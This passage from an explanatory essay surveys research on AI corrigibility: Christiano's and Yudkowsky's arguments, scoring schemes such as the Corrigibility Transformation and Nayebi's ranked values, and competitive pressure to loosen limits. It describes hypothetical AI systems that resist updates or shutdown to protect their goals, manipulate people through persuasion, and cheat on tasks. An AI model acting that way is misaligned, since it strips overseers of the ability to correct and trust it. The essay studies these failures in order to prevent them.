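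Christiano describes a system that acts on people's short-term preferences, including their preference for being able to switch it off. He thinks even a rough model of people can predict that they want a robot to stop when they press its off button and don't want it to lie to them. A system that accepts correction only because it shares people's long-term goals is less safe. If its idea of those goals is slightly wrong, it has a reason to resist correction.

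A corrigible system doesn't obstruct correction, but people still have to detect and understand its faults before they can reduce them. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract way of talking about how engineers improve a design by testing it, understanding the problems and devising fixes. A system's motives are especially hard to check, because different motives can produce the same good behaviour.

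Steady improvement also depends on each version resembling the last. Developers sometimes change a system's architecture or training method, and the new system may not be corrigible, however good its predecessor was. If the old system helped to design the new one, its good intentions offer some protection, but it could still make mistakes in the design.

A system might learn a slightly wrong version of corrigibility, and the argument about widening options would then apply to that too. For example, it might learn to keep people satisfied with how much control they have. While it is weak, it can do that only by giving them control. Once it is more capable, it may find that persuasion is easier. Yudkowsky worries that a principle that looked sound in a weak system can lead to extreme behaviour in a smarter one in this way.

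Christiano replies that smarter systems will be better at predicting what people would object to. That addresses the concern that a system will misunderstand people, but not that it will understand them and use that knowledge to get around their objections. His argument is stronger for systems that improve in small steps under close supervision than for systems whose abilities jump suddenly.

### Building systems that accept correction

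An ordinary objective gives a system a reason to resist updates. Suppose a robot expects to score 10 if it keeps its goal and 2 if it accepts an update, and blocking the update lowers its score by 1. The robot will block the update because it expects to score 9 that way, compared with 2 if it accepts.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) removes this incentive by changing how the system is scored. When the system accepts an update, it gets the score it predicts it would have earned if it could block the update at no cost. Here that score is 10, while actually blocking the update scores 9, so the system accepts. The paper extends the method so that a corrigible system makes any new agents corrigible too, and has no reason to deliberately change its own goals.

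The method worked in two small simulated worlds. A later version of *Corrigibility Transformation*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, found that the method also made language models behave corrigibly when researchers described the goal in the prompt. This is encouraging, but following a description in a prompt is easier than keeping a goal through long training.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi ranks a system's aims in strict order: deference to people, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and finally the task itself. The task reward has an upper limit, and the weights on the aims are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for a failure of deference. Nayebi proves that such a system is corrigible in a simple game in which a person may want to switch it off, even if each side knows things the other doesn't.

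The proofs for both approaches assume that the system pursues the objective its designers wrote. Training might instead produce a system that pursues something close to that objective, and a slightly wrong version of "deference" could be as exploitable as one of "happiness".

Simpler forms of correction already help with language-model agents. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 cheated far less when it could stop and ask for human help, though this doesn't show whether it would accept a correction that conflicted with its goals.

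Accepting correction is also risky, because the people correcting an AI may have bad aims. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* responds to the complaint that researchers would be alarmed whatever an AI did. If it resists changes to its values, people can't fix it, and if it doesn't resist, anyone who controls it can easily turn it to evil. The post still argues that letting people change an AI's values is important. Corrigibility moves the problem from the AI to the people and institutions that control it, which makes the problem more familiar but not necessarily smaller.

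### The pressure to loosen limits

If no AI suddenly takes over, Grace argues, the outcome depends on whether people correct AI systems faster than the systems gain influence. In this scenario, AI systems become a large part of how the world works, and people keep modifying them, changing their roles and building new ones.

As a rough model, suppose that harm is proportional to the remaining error multiplied by AI's influence. If people halve the error each year while influence doubles, harm stays the same. If influence triples each year, harm grows by half each year, even though each new system is better aligned than the last.

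Companies can control both speeds, but competition pushes them towards faster growth in influence. A company that checks its system's work every week will be slower than one that checks every month. A company that lowers q from 0.01 to 0.003 in the quantilizer table gets better results on both U and V, but the chance of choosing an overrated option more than triples. Its customers notice the improvement immediately, while an accident may not happen for years, or may happen to somebody else.

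Companies can also choose usability over limits, as Anthropic did when it released the more usable version of Mythos 5 instead of the one that had practised respecting limits. They are therefore more likely to keep a limit that barely reduces usefulness than a stricter one that makes a system annoying to work with. This is a practical reason to use methods like the χ² penalty, which kept most of the benefit in some settings. When a limit removes most of the benefit, as in the COVID simulation, companies are unlikely to keep it unless their competitors have to as well.
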